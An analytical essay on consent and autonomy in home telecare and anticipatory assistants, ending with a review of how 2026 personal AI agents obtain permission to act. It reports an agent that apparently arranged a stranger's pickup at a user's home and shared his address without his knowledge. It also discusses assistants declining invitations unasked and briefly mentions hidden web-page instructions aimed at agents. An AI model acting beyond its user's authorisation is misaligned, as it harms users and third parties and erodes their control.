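Much of this account comes from social workers, and it describes a few dozen people in one American city. Berridge and colleagues warn against generalizing from it to all Russian or Korean immigrants. Still, the study shows that some older people refuse monitoring for reasons that better sensors would not remove.

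Some residents kept the system but didn't use it as intended. Berridge (2015), in *Active subjects of passive monitoring*, describes "creative misuse" alongside refusal and quitting, and attributes much of the trouble to built-in assumptions about how older people live. Such a system treats a long bath or a morning in bed as a possible emergency. The resident can put up with the phone calls, stop having long baths, or stop using the system. If she gives up the baths, the system will record fewer false alerts.

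People can also work around a system to get something better out of it. Fothergill, Latham and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Proactive Telecare System to Support Independence, Health, and Well-Being*, tested a service in England that uses no sensors. Users press an "OK" button once a day, by a time they have chosen. If they don't, staff ring them, then a relative or friend, and finally the emergency services if the risk seems critical. One participant, who was lonely, deliberately left the button unpressed every day to get the call.

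If a user doesn't press the button, something may be wrong, whereas the Nest treated a lack of input as satisfaction. The service doesn't have to infer anything from how long somebody spends in the bathroom. Users decide each morning what to report, but they have to remember to do it. They missed seven presses on average in eight weeks, and one was relieved when the trial ended because "it did tie me down". Another participant dropped out for fear of falling on the way to the button.

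This was a feasibility trial with 30 people, so it can't show whether the service improves health. The effects were small, and loneliness scores rose by the same two points with and without the button. But the people who had the button mostly liked it. One compared it to a comfort blanket, and two who had been lonely said that the extra courtesy calls helped. They cared more about the conversation than about safety. However, only 52 of the 295 people the researchers approached had shown any interest, so the satisfied users are a selected group.

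### Whether monitoring enlarges choice

The case for monitoring is strongest when the alternative is a care home. *Understanding how, for whom and under what circumstances telecare can support independence* reports that most older people want to go on living in their own homes. Care home staff also observe residents far more closely than is possible with a sensor on a refrigerator. If sensors persuade an anxious family that their mother can safely stay at home, she keeps her kitchen, her neighbours and her own bedtime. It would be odd to call that a loss of choice because her son can look up when she got out of bed.

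Critics doubt that older people's wishes drive the use of these systems. Drawing on European research on telecare in use, Mort, Roberts and Callen (2013) argue in *Ageing with telecare* that home monitoring can coerce older people unless services respect those who refuse or "misuse" it. They attribute its promotion partly to shrinking care budgets. *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring* reports that Medicaid-funded care providers in the United States have turned to remote monitoring partly to reduce the cost of services. Berridge found that staff and relatives, who pushed for the system, cared mainly about safety and efficiency. Residents cared about safety, but also about privacy, control and company.

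Much of this dispute depends on what the sensors replace. The supporters are right if the sensors replace a care home, but if they replace visits from a care worker, Ruth loses company, practical help and somebody who might notice that she has stopped eating. The English trial found no sign that sensors replaced visits, since both groups had care workers for the same number of weeks. However, it didn't count the hours of care, so it would have missed a cut from ten hours a week to five.

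With a pendant, Ruth decides whether to report a fall. Suppose she slips, gets up after ten minutes with a bruise, and would rather her son didn't know, because he has been sending her brochures for care homes. With sensors, he may find out anyway. He may be right to worry, and the doctor may be glad of the information, but Ruth no longer decides whom to tell. A record of small mishaps might even hasten the move that the system was meant to prevent. Too few people moved in the English trial to rule this out.

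*Ethical implications of home telecare for older people* (2013) describes telecare as changing relationships and responsibilities, and argues that users and carers should keep a say in how a system develops after it is installed. That seems better than arguing about telecare in general, because a bed sensor that frees one person can oppress another.

What happens to a person who refuses monitoring also matters. The Russian residents who turned down QuietCare kept their flats and their emergency buttons, so the offer only added to their options, though it led to some awkward conversations with social workers. An older person whose council offers sensors or nothing is in a much worse position, even if the equipment and the consent form are identical. Living at home can also stop being a choice. If monitoring is successful, someone who is frightened and lonely at home and would prefer a care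 home could find it harder to persuade their family or council that they should move.

On present evidence, telecare reassures some willing users and may slightly improve their state of mind, but nobody has shown that it keeps people out of institutions. The main guide to its value is therefore the older person's own view of the trade-off, which is harder to obtain when the person has dementia.

### Dementia and wishes recorded in advance

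Agreeing to be monitored requires *capacity*, which is the ability to understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a decision. Capacity depends on the decision and can vary from day to day. For example, someone who can no longer manage a bank account may still understand that a mat by the bed will phone her daughter if she gets up at night.

Dementia strengthens the case for monitoring, because a person who goes out at three in the morning may not realise that she needs help, let alone press an alarm button. It also weakens the safeguards. When the call centre rings, she may say she is fine when she isn't, or be frightened by a voice from a speaker. If she can't remember agreeing to the sensors, she can't easily ask for their removal. She may unplug them instead, and only someone who knows her can tell whether she is objecting or has made a mistake.

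The studies above provide very little evidence about people with cognitive impairment. Such people could join the English trial if they had a carer living with them or nearby, but only people without cognitive impairment were invited to the quality-of-life study. The small improvement that Hirani and colleagues found may therefore not apply to people with dementia. Berridge and colleagues left out four of QuietCare's 23 users because of serious illness and dementia. Researchers often have to exclude people who can't give a reliable interview, but as a result they know least about the users who would find it hardest to object to monitoring.

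*I had eyes on me to help me* reports on older adults at an earlier stage of decline who had a monitoring system at home. They had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia. Many worried at first about being seen undressed, but the worry faded when they understood that the device recorded them only as silhouettes. One man of 73 felt that tracking how he walked "steps on your privacy a little", yet he had no concerns about how the data were collected.

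The researchers explain this by separating *physical privacy*, which is about who can see a person's body and home, from *informational privacy*, which is about who can obtain and share the data. A silhouette protects physical privacy quite well but not informational privacy, because it can still show an insurer, or a son looking into care homes, that somebody's walking has slowed down. People therefore need to be asked both whether they mind the camera and, in words they can follow, who should receive what it records.

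*Supported decision-making* means helping a person to make a decision instead of making it for her. *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns*, a paper on smart homes for frail older people, groups it with informed consent as one of six areas that need continuing attention. For example, a relative might set off a bed sensor in front of an older woman so that she hears her daughter's phone ring, let her try the sensor for a week, and then ask again whether she wants it. This takes the relative an afternoon or two, and it tests whether she understands the device, which a signature on a form doesn't.

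Another approach is to ask people what they want while they can still say. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* presents a tool that people can use by themselves to make decisions about technology early. Its designers were concerned that families encounter these products without clear information about the risks, which include isolation, inaccurate data and a loss of control. They also mention that families waste money on equipment that turns out not to suit them.

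However, the same paper acknowledges that people are poor at imagining what monitoring will be like. The participants with mild cognitive impairment would have recorded a stronger objection before they had the device than after. It's hard to say which answer should count. They were better informed the second time, but they may also have got used to something they would once have refused, and nobody measured which of these explained the change. A short trial of the equipment before people record their wishes would leave them better informed, but living with the device could still change what they think of it.

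A useful record would therefore be more specific than "yes" or "no" to monitoring. Ruth might accept a sensor on the front door but never a camera in the bathroom, and allow alerts to go to her daughter but not to her son. She could say whether she would accept more monitoring if the alternative were a care home. She could also say what should happen if she later seems distressed by something she agreed to, or content with something she refused.

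Without that last instruction, her family will have to choose between what she wrote in the document and what she wants now. If she keeps pulling the sensor off the door, her approval five years ago is a weak reason to keep putting it back. The risk that she will walk into traffic is a much stronger reason, and giving it would be more honest than saying she consented.

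## When acting on an inferred need overrides the person

If Ruth pulls the sensor off the door and her daughter puts it back, both women know that the daughter has overridden her. It is harder to tell whether an anticipatory system has overridden someone, because the system usually acts before the person has said anything. The person may be grateful, object later, or never find out.

In the loosest sense, a system overrides people whenever it acts without their decision, but hardly anyone minds when a hallway light turns on as they walk under it. It is harder to say when a person has a real complaint.

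### Two kinds of freedom

Brey uses the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between *negative freedom*, the ability to act without obstruction by others, and *positive freedom*, being one's own master, which includes making one's own decisions. (Later in the paper, Brey swaps the two labels.) He thinks ambient intelligence could increase both. A home that responds to small movements lets people do more, and a system that correctly tells them what they need may help them understand themselves. But a smart object can also act against its user's wishes or tell her what she ought to want.

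Brey doubts that better technology would remove the danger. Objects that infer needs badly will often do the wrong thing, while those that infer them very well may do so in ways too complex to explain. A user who disagrees then has to distrust either the machine or herself. Brey concludes that she loses control in both cases. His argument about bad inferences is convincing, but the one about good inferences assumes that the system can't give her a reason she could check. If a system tells Sal, "You worked past nine on three evenings this week," she can check that against her own memory and still decide that it doesn't matter.

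### Technology paternalism

Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas coined the term *technology paternalism* for machines overruling people for their own good. *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* (Nova, 2008) quotes their main arguments. One of their examples is a car that beeps when somebody hasn't fastened a seat belt. They worried that machines following coded rules could become "absolute" forces that nobody can overrule, and they recommended that people almost always be able to overrule them. They also saw a conflict between this control and Weiser's ideal of computers that people use without noticing, because people have to see a machine and pay attention to it to control it.

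Spiekermann and Pallas held that the engineers and marketers of the technology, and the regulators who influence its design, are responsible for this kind of paternalism. Kühler, writing about health apps that analyse a user's data and tailor their own advice, argues instead that the AI system itself is the paternalist, because nobody can trace such advice back to an engineer. This may be true of a particular recommendation that no engineer foresaw, but somebody still decided to let the app act on its recommendations without asking, and that person can answer for the decision.

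Another criticism comes from fieldwork on British road maintenance. Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007), in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, ask whether such workplaces were already paternalistic before the new devices arrived, in which case the devices may only enforce existing rules. They also found that both managers and workers invoked health and safety to get what they wanted. A manager could see a satellite tracker in a van as a safety measure, while a driver could see it as an instrument of control, a toy or a status symbol, so you can't tell from a tracker's specification whether it overrides anyone.

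The concept of paternalism also fits anticipatory assistants poorly. Kinder and colleagues quote its definition as "uncontrolled autonomous action of machines that cannot be overruled by object owners". A seat-belt alarm sounds even though its makers know the driver may not want to buckle up. An anticipatory assistant, by contrast, acts because its software predicts that the user wants the result, and the user can often reverse what it did. Such an assistant can still take decisions away from people, even if it doesn't meet the definition of paternalism.

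Rochi (2024), in *Essays on Technology Paternalism*, developed and validated a questionnaire that measures how paternalistic people find smart products such as speakers and robot vacuum cleaners. This is useful for studying why people resist a product, but asking people whether they feel patronised won't settle whether an assistant has overridden them, because someone who never learns what her assistant did on her behalf has no reason to feel patronised by it.

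### Wanting something and wanting to want it

An assistant can also fail people by giving them exactly what they want. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) explains how. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires. A *second-order volition* is Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to determine what they do. On Frankfurt's account, a person with free will is "free to want what he wants to want", as quoted in lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame.

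Greenspan, another philosopher, gives the more ordinary example of a smoker who doesn't want to be a smoker. An assistant could learn how quickly she gets through a packet and order the next one before she runs out. She would smoke every cigarette and never send a packet back, so the log would record every prediction as a success. Yet the assistant would be serving the desire she hoped to resist, and it would have removed the walk to the shop, during which she might have changed her mind. More purchase data would only make it better at this, because purchases record the desire she acted on, whether or not it was the one she wanted to act on.

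An assistant has weak grounds for refusing, on its own initiative, to buy cigarettes for a smoker. It would have to infer that she doesn't want to act on her craving from something like a late-night search for nicotine patches, which is much weaker evidence than a year of purchases. It would also be obstructing her for the sake of a wish she may not have. But if she has told it not to order cigarettes even when she asks, refusing carries out her own decision. She should also say how she can change her mind, as people should when they record their wishes before dementia.

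Frankfurt's distinction has a limit here, because a system that can shift people's preferences may also change what they want to want. If the assistant's deliveries make smoking so easy that the smoker stops wishing to quit, her desires will no longer conflict, but partly because of the assistant. To judge whether she is now acting freely, one would need to know how she came to be satisfied with wanting to smoke.

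### Choosing not to choose

An assistant that asks before every action may also override the person's choice. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) points out that people often prefer to leave decisions about matters such as health care or pensions to an institution they trust. They may be short of time and attention, or aware that they know too little. Leaving the decision to someone else is then their choice, and an institution that insists they decide anyway overrides it. Sunstein calls this *choice-requiring paternalism*.

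In his view, whether people should choose for themselves depends largely on the burden of making decisions and the harm caused by errors. Suppose Sal gets 60 scheduling requests a month and spends two minutes on each, or two hours in total. If an assistant handles them all but gets three wrong, and each mistake takes her 20 minutes to repair, she still saves an hour a month. But if one of those mistakes makes her miss her brother's wedding, the harm outweighs the time saved.

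Sunstein's argument shows that a system does not wrong people simply by deciding for them. If Sal has told her assistant to deal with routine meetings and it keeps checking with her, it is ignoring her instruction. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), a paper on machine-learning decision systems, makes the compatible point that nobody could control every part of their own life, so the goal should be to decide when and in what form to give up control.

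But the argument holds only if somebody has made that decision. Sunstein writes that people choose not to choose, "or would do so if they were asked". If Sal has handed a decision over, her assistant has her authority, but if she only would have done so if asked, the assistant is relying on a prediction that could be wrong. In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that "choice" can mean something a person does or the set of alternatives a person faces. Someone who bought a phone with the assistant already switched on has not had a choice in either sense.

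The argument that the person delegated the decision also fails when they delegated a different one. Someone who lets an assistant move meetings has not agreed to let it decline invitations from friends. The argument is weaker when people trust an assistant without knowing that a seller pays its operator, or when they can't reverse a decision, as happened to Xcel's customers in Colorado.

In *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, Sunstein (2017) recommends *simplified active choosing* as a compromise for many situations. People are asked to choose but may take a default instead. An assistant could do this by asking Sal once whether she wants to answer invitations herself or leave a certain kind to the software. She would still make a real decision, but she would answer one question instead of 60 a month.

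### Explicit, standing and presumed consent

*Explicit consent* is approval of a particular act before it happens, such as saying yes when the assistant asks whether to decline a meeting. A *standing permission* covers a class of acts, such as declining any meeting before nine. With *presumed consent*, nobody has asked the person, and the system or its maker assumes she would agree.

Explicit consent is the most specific of these, but it can still be nearly worthless. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes someone rushing to meet a deadline while a software update keeps interrupting. The person clicks "Agree" to get rid of it, without time to read the terms. The click is explicit, but the person doesn't know what it permits. An assistant that asks Sal to approve 30 actions at once will probably get the same kind of click.

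A system meant to save its user's attention has to rely mostly on standing permissions. Brey notes that nobody could constantly authorise hundreds of invisible devices to record and share data, so designers have to build the authorisations in. Users then mostly have to trust settings that someone else chose. Their permission is now presumed rather than given, although the settings page may look the same. Who chose a setting, and whether that person understood it, matters more than whether it is on or off.

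Presumed consent is sometimes enough. A person unconscious in a fire can't answer a question, and it is reasonable to assume that she wants the door open. That assumption is much weaker when the system could easily have asked. A lack of complaints also doesn't amount to ongoing permission, since people may stay silent for the same reasons Nest owners did.

### A test for inferred needs

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any action that a system takes on an inferred need:

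1. Did the person authorise this kind of act? Sunstein's defence of delegation depends on the answer.
2. Would she notice it? If not, she can't object or withdraw her permission.
3. Can she undo it cheaply? Spiekermann and Pallas wanted people to keep the last word, which is worth little if using it takes an afternoon.
4. Does it touch other people? She can't consent for them, and she can't make them forget a message.
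5. Is the decision one she would want to make herself? The reluctant smoker shows why her past behaviour can't answer this alone.

If the person has knowingly authorised this kind of act, can find out what the system did, and can withdraw the permission, the system is carrying out her decision, even if it does so badly. Without her authorisation, all four other answers need to be favourable, and good answers can't make up for a bad one. When the answers are unclear, the system should ask her.

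For example, Sal's friend Maya invites her to dinner on Thursday. Sal's calendar shows three late meetings and an early flight on Friday. Her assistant infers that she is tired and tells Maya that Sal can't come. The table compares this case with five variations.

| What the assistant does | Authorised? | Noticed? | Cheap to undo? | Touches others? | Hers to decide? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
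| Declines Maya's dinner silently | No | Perhaps never | No | Yes | Yes | Overrides her |
| Declines it and tells Sal at once | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Overrides her |
| Drafts a refusal for Sal to send | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Acceptable |
| Declines an automated webinar invitation and lists it | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No | Acceptable |
| Declines work drinks after two late nights, as Sal instructed, and lists it | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | She handed it over | Acceptable |
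| Declines a close colleague's farewell drinks under the same instruction | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Should have asked |

Telling Sal at once is an improvement, but it doesn't change the verdict. She can write to Maya within the minute and say that she is coming after all. Maya has still read the refusal, and may have offered the place to someone else or wondered what she did wrong. Drafting the refusal does change the verdict, because nothing reaches Maya until Sal sends it. (A draft may still influence Sal, much as a predicted rating influences someone who is about to rate a film.)

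A system can sometimes act without permission, as in the webinar case. No one is waiting for an answer, Sal can sign up again in a few seconds, and few people would want to spend their evening on the question. If the webinar had only 20 places and Sal had been trying to get one for months, the system would need permission.

Sal's instruction about work drinks literally covers the farewell party. But she was probably thinking of the weekly pub trip when she gave it, and the farewell party is a one-time event. A good human assistant would check with her. Software that can't recognise such an exception needs a narrower permission, such as one limited to recurring events.

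The content of the message can matter too. If the assistant tells Maya that Sal is too tired to come, it has passed on a guess about Sal's health. If it invents another engagement, Sal will have to keep up a lie she didn't tell. Permission to decline an invitation doesn't include permission to do either.

A weakness of the test is that it judges one act at a time. Suppose Sal has had a terrible month and tells the assistant to decline everything until further notice. Each refusal is then her own choice. But if she forgets the instruction and Maya gives up after the fourth refusal, Sal has lost something she didn't mean to give up with any of them. Broad permissions therefore need an end date, or at least an occasional reminder that they are still in force.

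### When the inference is right

The hardest case for the test is one in which the assistant made no mistake. Sal was exhausted on Thursday and would have said no to Maya's dinner if the assistant had asked her. She spent the evening asleep, as she wanted, so it's not obvious what she has to complain about.

Brey would say that she has lost something anyway. He writes that even an obedient slave that can tell us what we want and should decide "is still, in a way, our master". This is too broad, since it would make every competent secretary a master. A secretary works within instructions that the employer can change, and an assistant with a well-understood standing permission is in much the same position. Brey's worry applies better to an assistant that has taken on the role without permission.

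In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt describes a person whose will matches his second-order volitions, but who feels a lack of freedom because he knows that the match "is not his own doing but only a happy chance". Frankfurt was writing about conflicts within one person, but the idea extends fairly naturally to Sal and her assistant. The assistant's refusal matched her wishes, but she had no part in bringing that about.

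An assistant that predicts Sal well would have accepted the invitation if she had wanted to go, so chance had little to do with its refusal matching her wishes. But this holds only when the reasons that would change her mind are in its data. If Maya had told Sal at the bus stop that she was getting divorced, Sal would have gone to dinner however tired she was. The assistant would have had no record of the conversation and would have sent the same refusal.

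Even if the assistant perfectly predicts Sal's reply, Sal hasn't given Maya's invitation the moment's thought that Maya might expect from her. Scanlon argues that moral criticism applies to people whose actions depend on their own critical reflection, and that we can ask them to justify their decisions but not their height. When Maya asks on Friday why Sal didn't come, Sal can defend a decision she never made or admit that her software made it, and neither is much of an answer to a friend.

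Sal would have agreed not to go to dinner, but that doesn't mean she would have agreed to let the assistant turn Maya down for her. People can easily accept the first without accepting the second. The guitarist in the studio flat, for example, was glad to have the music turned down but insisted on being asked.

If Sal would have said yes to both, the assistant has done her very little wrong, and on Friday she may not mind and may tell it to do the same next time. This still doesn't justify a policy of acting without asking, because the assistant can't tell in advance when it will be right. On Thursday afternoon it had only a probability that she would agree. If it is right about 95 per cent of her invitations and she gets 40 a year, it will accept or refuse two of them against her wishes. Asking her about all 40, at 15 seconds each, would take ten minutes a year.

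Spending those ten minutes on a hallway light wouldn't be worthwhile, since a mistake means only a few seconds of darkness. Most people would probably spend them on invitations from friends. Sal may be an exception, and if she finds the questions tiresome, she can tell the assistant to stop asking. It would then be acting with her permission instead of presuming it.

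## How the personal AI agents of 2026 get permission to act

In the autumn of 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a personal *agent*, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other apps and keeps working after its user has closed the chat. Such an agent could turn down Maya's dinner. It may also find something to do at three in the morning, when it can't sensibly ask its user, so its maker and its user have to decide beforehand what it may do by itself.

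### Muse, dots and Claude Duet

Meta launched Muse on 8 September, OpenAI launched *dots* on 29 September, and Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October. Neither Muse nor Duet had reached European consumers by 3 December, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT. It has its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise that a dot will bring people finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". In one of the company's examples, a dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

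At first, individuals could get a dot only with ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use them. Nine weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the $20 Plus plan worldwide, including Europe. The release to Plus subscribers is gradual and limited to adults. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) notes that anyone who finds a dot on their account can pause it.

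OpenAI also reversed a default for large organisations on its Enterprise plan. In September, they got dots only if an administrator switched them on. In December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that dots are now on by default for them, so a company that makes no decision will have dots.

### From reading to acting

At first, OpenAI's dots can use only their own computers. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that his dot asked for access to other tools as his tasks required them. If a user wants their dot to find a receipt, for example, it will ask to connect to their email.

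The connection can remain after the search for the receipt ends. When a dot has no request to work on, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help, which OpenAI calls *proactive research*. It uses read-only tools for this, so it can open Sal's messages but can't answer or delete them.

Read-only access prevents many kinds of harm, but an agent that can only read can still affect what a person does. Dan Shipper tested a dot for several days before the launch. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes rebooking a flight and getting a warning that the new time clashed with a meeting request he hadn't yet read. This anticipation was useful and left the decision to him. His dot also filtered his email and work messages so that he could deal with them without opening his inbox. Such a filter influences which messages get his attention, without asking him to approve the ones it leaves out.

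*Custom Rules* apply to anything a dot does beyond reading. According to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026), users can allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. Sal might let her dot accept meetings with colleagues, require it to ask before writing to friends, and block it from using her bank account. In terms of Horvitz's rule, blocking an action sets its threshold so high that the dot never takes it, however likely it is that Sal wants it.

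Rules work well for separating one kind of action from another. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* contrasts letting an AI find a better deal on an internet bill with letting it sign the customer up with a new provider. Sal could allow the first and require approval for the second. Rules work less well when permission should depend on the circumstances. Sal's instruction about work drinks, for example, also covered a colleague's farewell party.

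OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists "a separate check before dots act". Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, shows one way to build such a check. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* says recent versions start in auto mode by default in the two most common settings, a terminal and the VS Code editor.

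A second model can catch an action that breaks a rule or looks dangerous. If 5 per cent of an agent's planned actions are mistakes and the second model catches four-fifths of them, only 1 per cent of the planned actions go ahead as mistakes. But this assumes the second model has the information it needs. Neither model would have access to what Maya told Sal at the bus stop, so both might approve of declining her dinner.

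While a dot is working, Sal can open *Activity View* to watch and redirect it. This suits a long job such as a flat search, because she can correct the budget halfway through. It is less useful for a message, which takes a second to send. She also has to remember to look, and most of the Nest owners interviewed after a year or more had stopped looking. At launch, Voorhees couldn't search his conversation with his dot, so he had to scroll through it to find something from earlier in the day.

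Users must always take some actions themselves, such as changing a password. A fixed limit makes sense here because a mistake could lock Sal out of the account she would need to fix it.

### Dinner for someone working late

*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration from the launch in which a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, and suggests two food deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the dot shows the order details and waits for approval before placing the order.

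Several decisions go into that meal, and the user makes only some of them:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the dot may read the calendar | The user, beforehand |
| Whether this is a good moment to interrupt | The dot |
| Whether a late worker needs a delivery | The dot |
| Which two meals to offer | The dot |
| Which of the two to have | The user |
| Whether to place the order | The user |

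The dot is proactive here, because nothing arrives if the user ignores it. It spends no money without permission, and the second approval lets the user spot a wrong address or a high delivery charge. This is acceptable under the test for inferred needs.

Even so, the dot has narrowed a broad question about the evening to a choice between two meals. The user may have leftovers, or may have been about to stop work and cook. They can tell the dot so, but that takes more effort than tapping an option. If 40 restaurants deliver nearby, the dot has also ruled out at least 38, and the user doesn't know which.

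The choice also gives the dot rather narrow evidence. After 30 such evenings, it may have learned that its user prefers noodles to pizza, but it will have learned much less about whether they would rather have gone home, because that was never an option.

Approval before payment is a natural safeguard, and OpenAI uses it in another of its examples. A dot finds that a television its user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Steps that involve no payment can matter too. In an example from the same list, a dot finds a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. A careless change could take away a volunteer's free Saturday, and although the organiser's approval would catch some mistakes, it isn't a substitute for the volunteer's own approval.

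### The Marketplace pickup

In the dinner demonstration, the user sees the details before anything happens, but Matt Robb, who used Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing, says he found out afterwards.

In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) recounts what Robb posted on Threads in September. According to his screenshots, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out his address and arranged a pickup. The buyer went to his building and waited, but Robb didn't know anyone was coming and found out only when Muse told him later. He then told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any more pickups.

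David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs replied that he had contacted Robb privately to investigate. He added that Meta had investigated similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. The investigation was still open when Sood wrote about it on 28 September. Sood reasonably concluded that Muse might have either overstepped its permissions or done exactly what Robb had authorised.

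Singleton's general statement is compatible with Robb's surprise. Robb might have told Muse to sell the item and take care of the details, and Muse might have treated the pickup as one of them. Or he might have approved a request without realizing that a stranger would come to his home. In either case, Meta would have a record of his permission, and he would still have been surprised. Muse might also have had no permission at all, in which case Meta's findings about earlier reports do not help explain what happened.

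To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would need Robb's original instruction and the exact wording of anything he approved. A record that he pressed "yes" would show very little on its own, because the request might have read only "Arrange pickup?" or might have given the buyer's name, the address and the time.

Meta was also judging its own product. "Correctly asked" could mean that Muse asked whenever its rules required, which doesn't show that people understood the question. The opposing evidence is one person's account, so it can't show how often such things happen. Muse may have arranged many pickups that satisfied everyone involved.

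The incident still illustrates how a single task can contain decisions with very different stakes. If Muse wrongly tells a buyer that an item is available, it can send a correction. Robb could withdraw from an agreed price with some embarrassment. But he can't make a buyer forget his address, and he can't give back the time the buyer spent waiting. Sood would consider letting an agent answer messages about availability or haggle within a set range, but would not let it arrange an in-person meeting.

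Asking the user only before releasing the address needn't be much of a burden. If 15 people enquire about an item and each exchange takes six messages, asking about every message would mean 90 requests, but asking only about the address would probably mean one or two.

Robb's own remedy is close to this, but his instruction covers only pickups. Taken literally, it doesn't stop Muse from giving his address to a courier or agreeing that he will meet a buyer in a car park. After an unpleasant surprise, people tend to write a rule against that particular surprise, so an agent that follows rules literally may still cause a slightly different one.

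### Asking every time or asking once

Early reviewers had different experiences with permission requests. Shipper had "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages" and thought his dot was too buggy to recommend, even though it had become his main way of using ChatGPT. He expected OpenAI to fix many of the bugs within a week or two. Voorhees, writing a few days after the launch, thought the requests "felt natural" and liked being able to extend his dot's access gradually.

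Voorhees was less happy with how dots connect to a user's own computers. He has several Macs, but his dot could use only one at a time, and he had to authorise each from the machine itself. To have the dot update a script on a home computer while he was in a coffee shop, he first had to connect to that computer remotely and grant permission. This is inconvenient, but it may also improve security, because someone who got into his ChatGPT account couldn't give the dot access to his other machines just by asking it.

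Both reviewers write about technology and had used their dots for only a few days. Their impressions can't show how ordinary users would respond to their five-hundredth permission request, which they might approve without reading.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that Sal's dot takes 100 actions a day and that she would object to two of them. If it asks about everything, she gets tired and reads only one request in ten, approving the rest unread. If it asks about ten actions, she reads nine out of ten. The results depend on which ten it chooses:

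| The dot asks about | Unwanted actions among the requests | Unwanted actions Sal stops | Unwanted actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| The 10 it rates as riskiest | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 at random | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.82 |

Asking less can therefore protect Sal better, provided the dot is good at picking out the actions she would mind. If it picks no better than chance, she gets 90 fewer interruptions but about the same number of unwanted actions. The table also counts all unwanted actions equally, so a dot that asked about every message to a friend and ignored badly named files would do better than the totals suggest.

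Standing permissions are another way to reduce requests. When Claude Code asks for approval in manual mode, one possible answer is "Yes, and don't ask again", according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure permissions*. This is convenient for a programmer who runs the same harmless command 50 times a day. But the offer interrupts their work, so they decide about every later action of that kind while they are thinking about only one and want to get back to work.

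People can also give standing permission without noticing. Since 2 December, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) says the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Sal may think she has approved one visit to a shop's website, but her approval lasts for the whole session. The website usually sets the session's length, which may be minutes for a bank and months for a shop.

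A long session matters more because web pages can contain hidden instructions meant for AI agents. OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but don't remove it. With OpenAI's 1Password connection, the AI model never receives the password. This makes the password harder to steal but doesn't prevent misuse of an account that is already open.

Requiring separate approval for purchases limits the damage an agent can do. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. A dot could then be signed in to a shop for weeks and still have to ask before buying anything through Wallet. The same article reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses. People will then be able to copy a dot into a conversation with others, some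 of whom will never have agreed to any of its permissions.

Standing permissions also go out of date. Suppose that Sal gives her dot 20 of them in the first month, and that each has a 3 per cent chance per month of no longer matching what she wants. She may have changed jobs, or fallen out with someone whose invitations the dot always accepts. After a year, the expected number of outdated permissions is:

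20 × (1 − 0.97¹²) ≈ 6

If the dot asked her to renew all 20 every three months, fewer than two would be out of date just before each renewal. But she would have to answer 80 more questions a year, and she might not read those either.

Sal can't easily tell which six are out of date. She would discover some through a mistake, like Robb's buyer. Others would go unnoticed, for example if the dot declined an invitation without telling her. Dots have been on sale for only about two months, so nobody yet knows how well people remember permissions they gave a year ago. The Nest owners had far less to remember, and their thermostats' records still surprised some of them.

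## Designs that leave the choice with the user, and how well they work

If six of Sal's 20 permissions are out of date, she needs a way to find and change them without reviewing the whole list every week. Smart home designers have worked on simpler versions of this problem for well over a decade. Several of their solutions would suit an agent that handles mail, money or bookings, although researchers have tried only some of them in people's homes.

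### Marking exceptions

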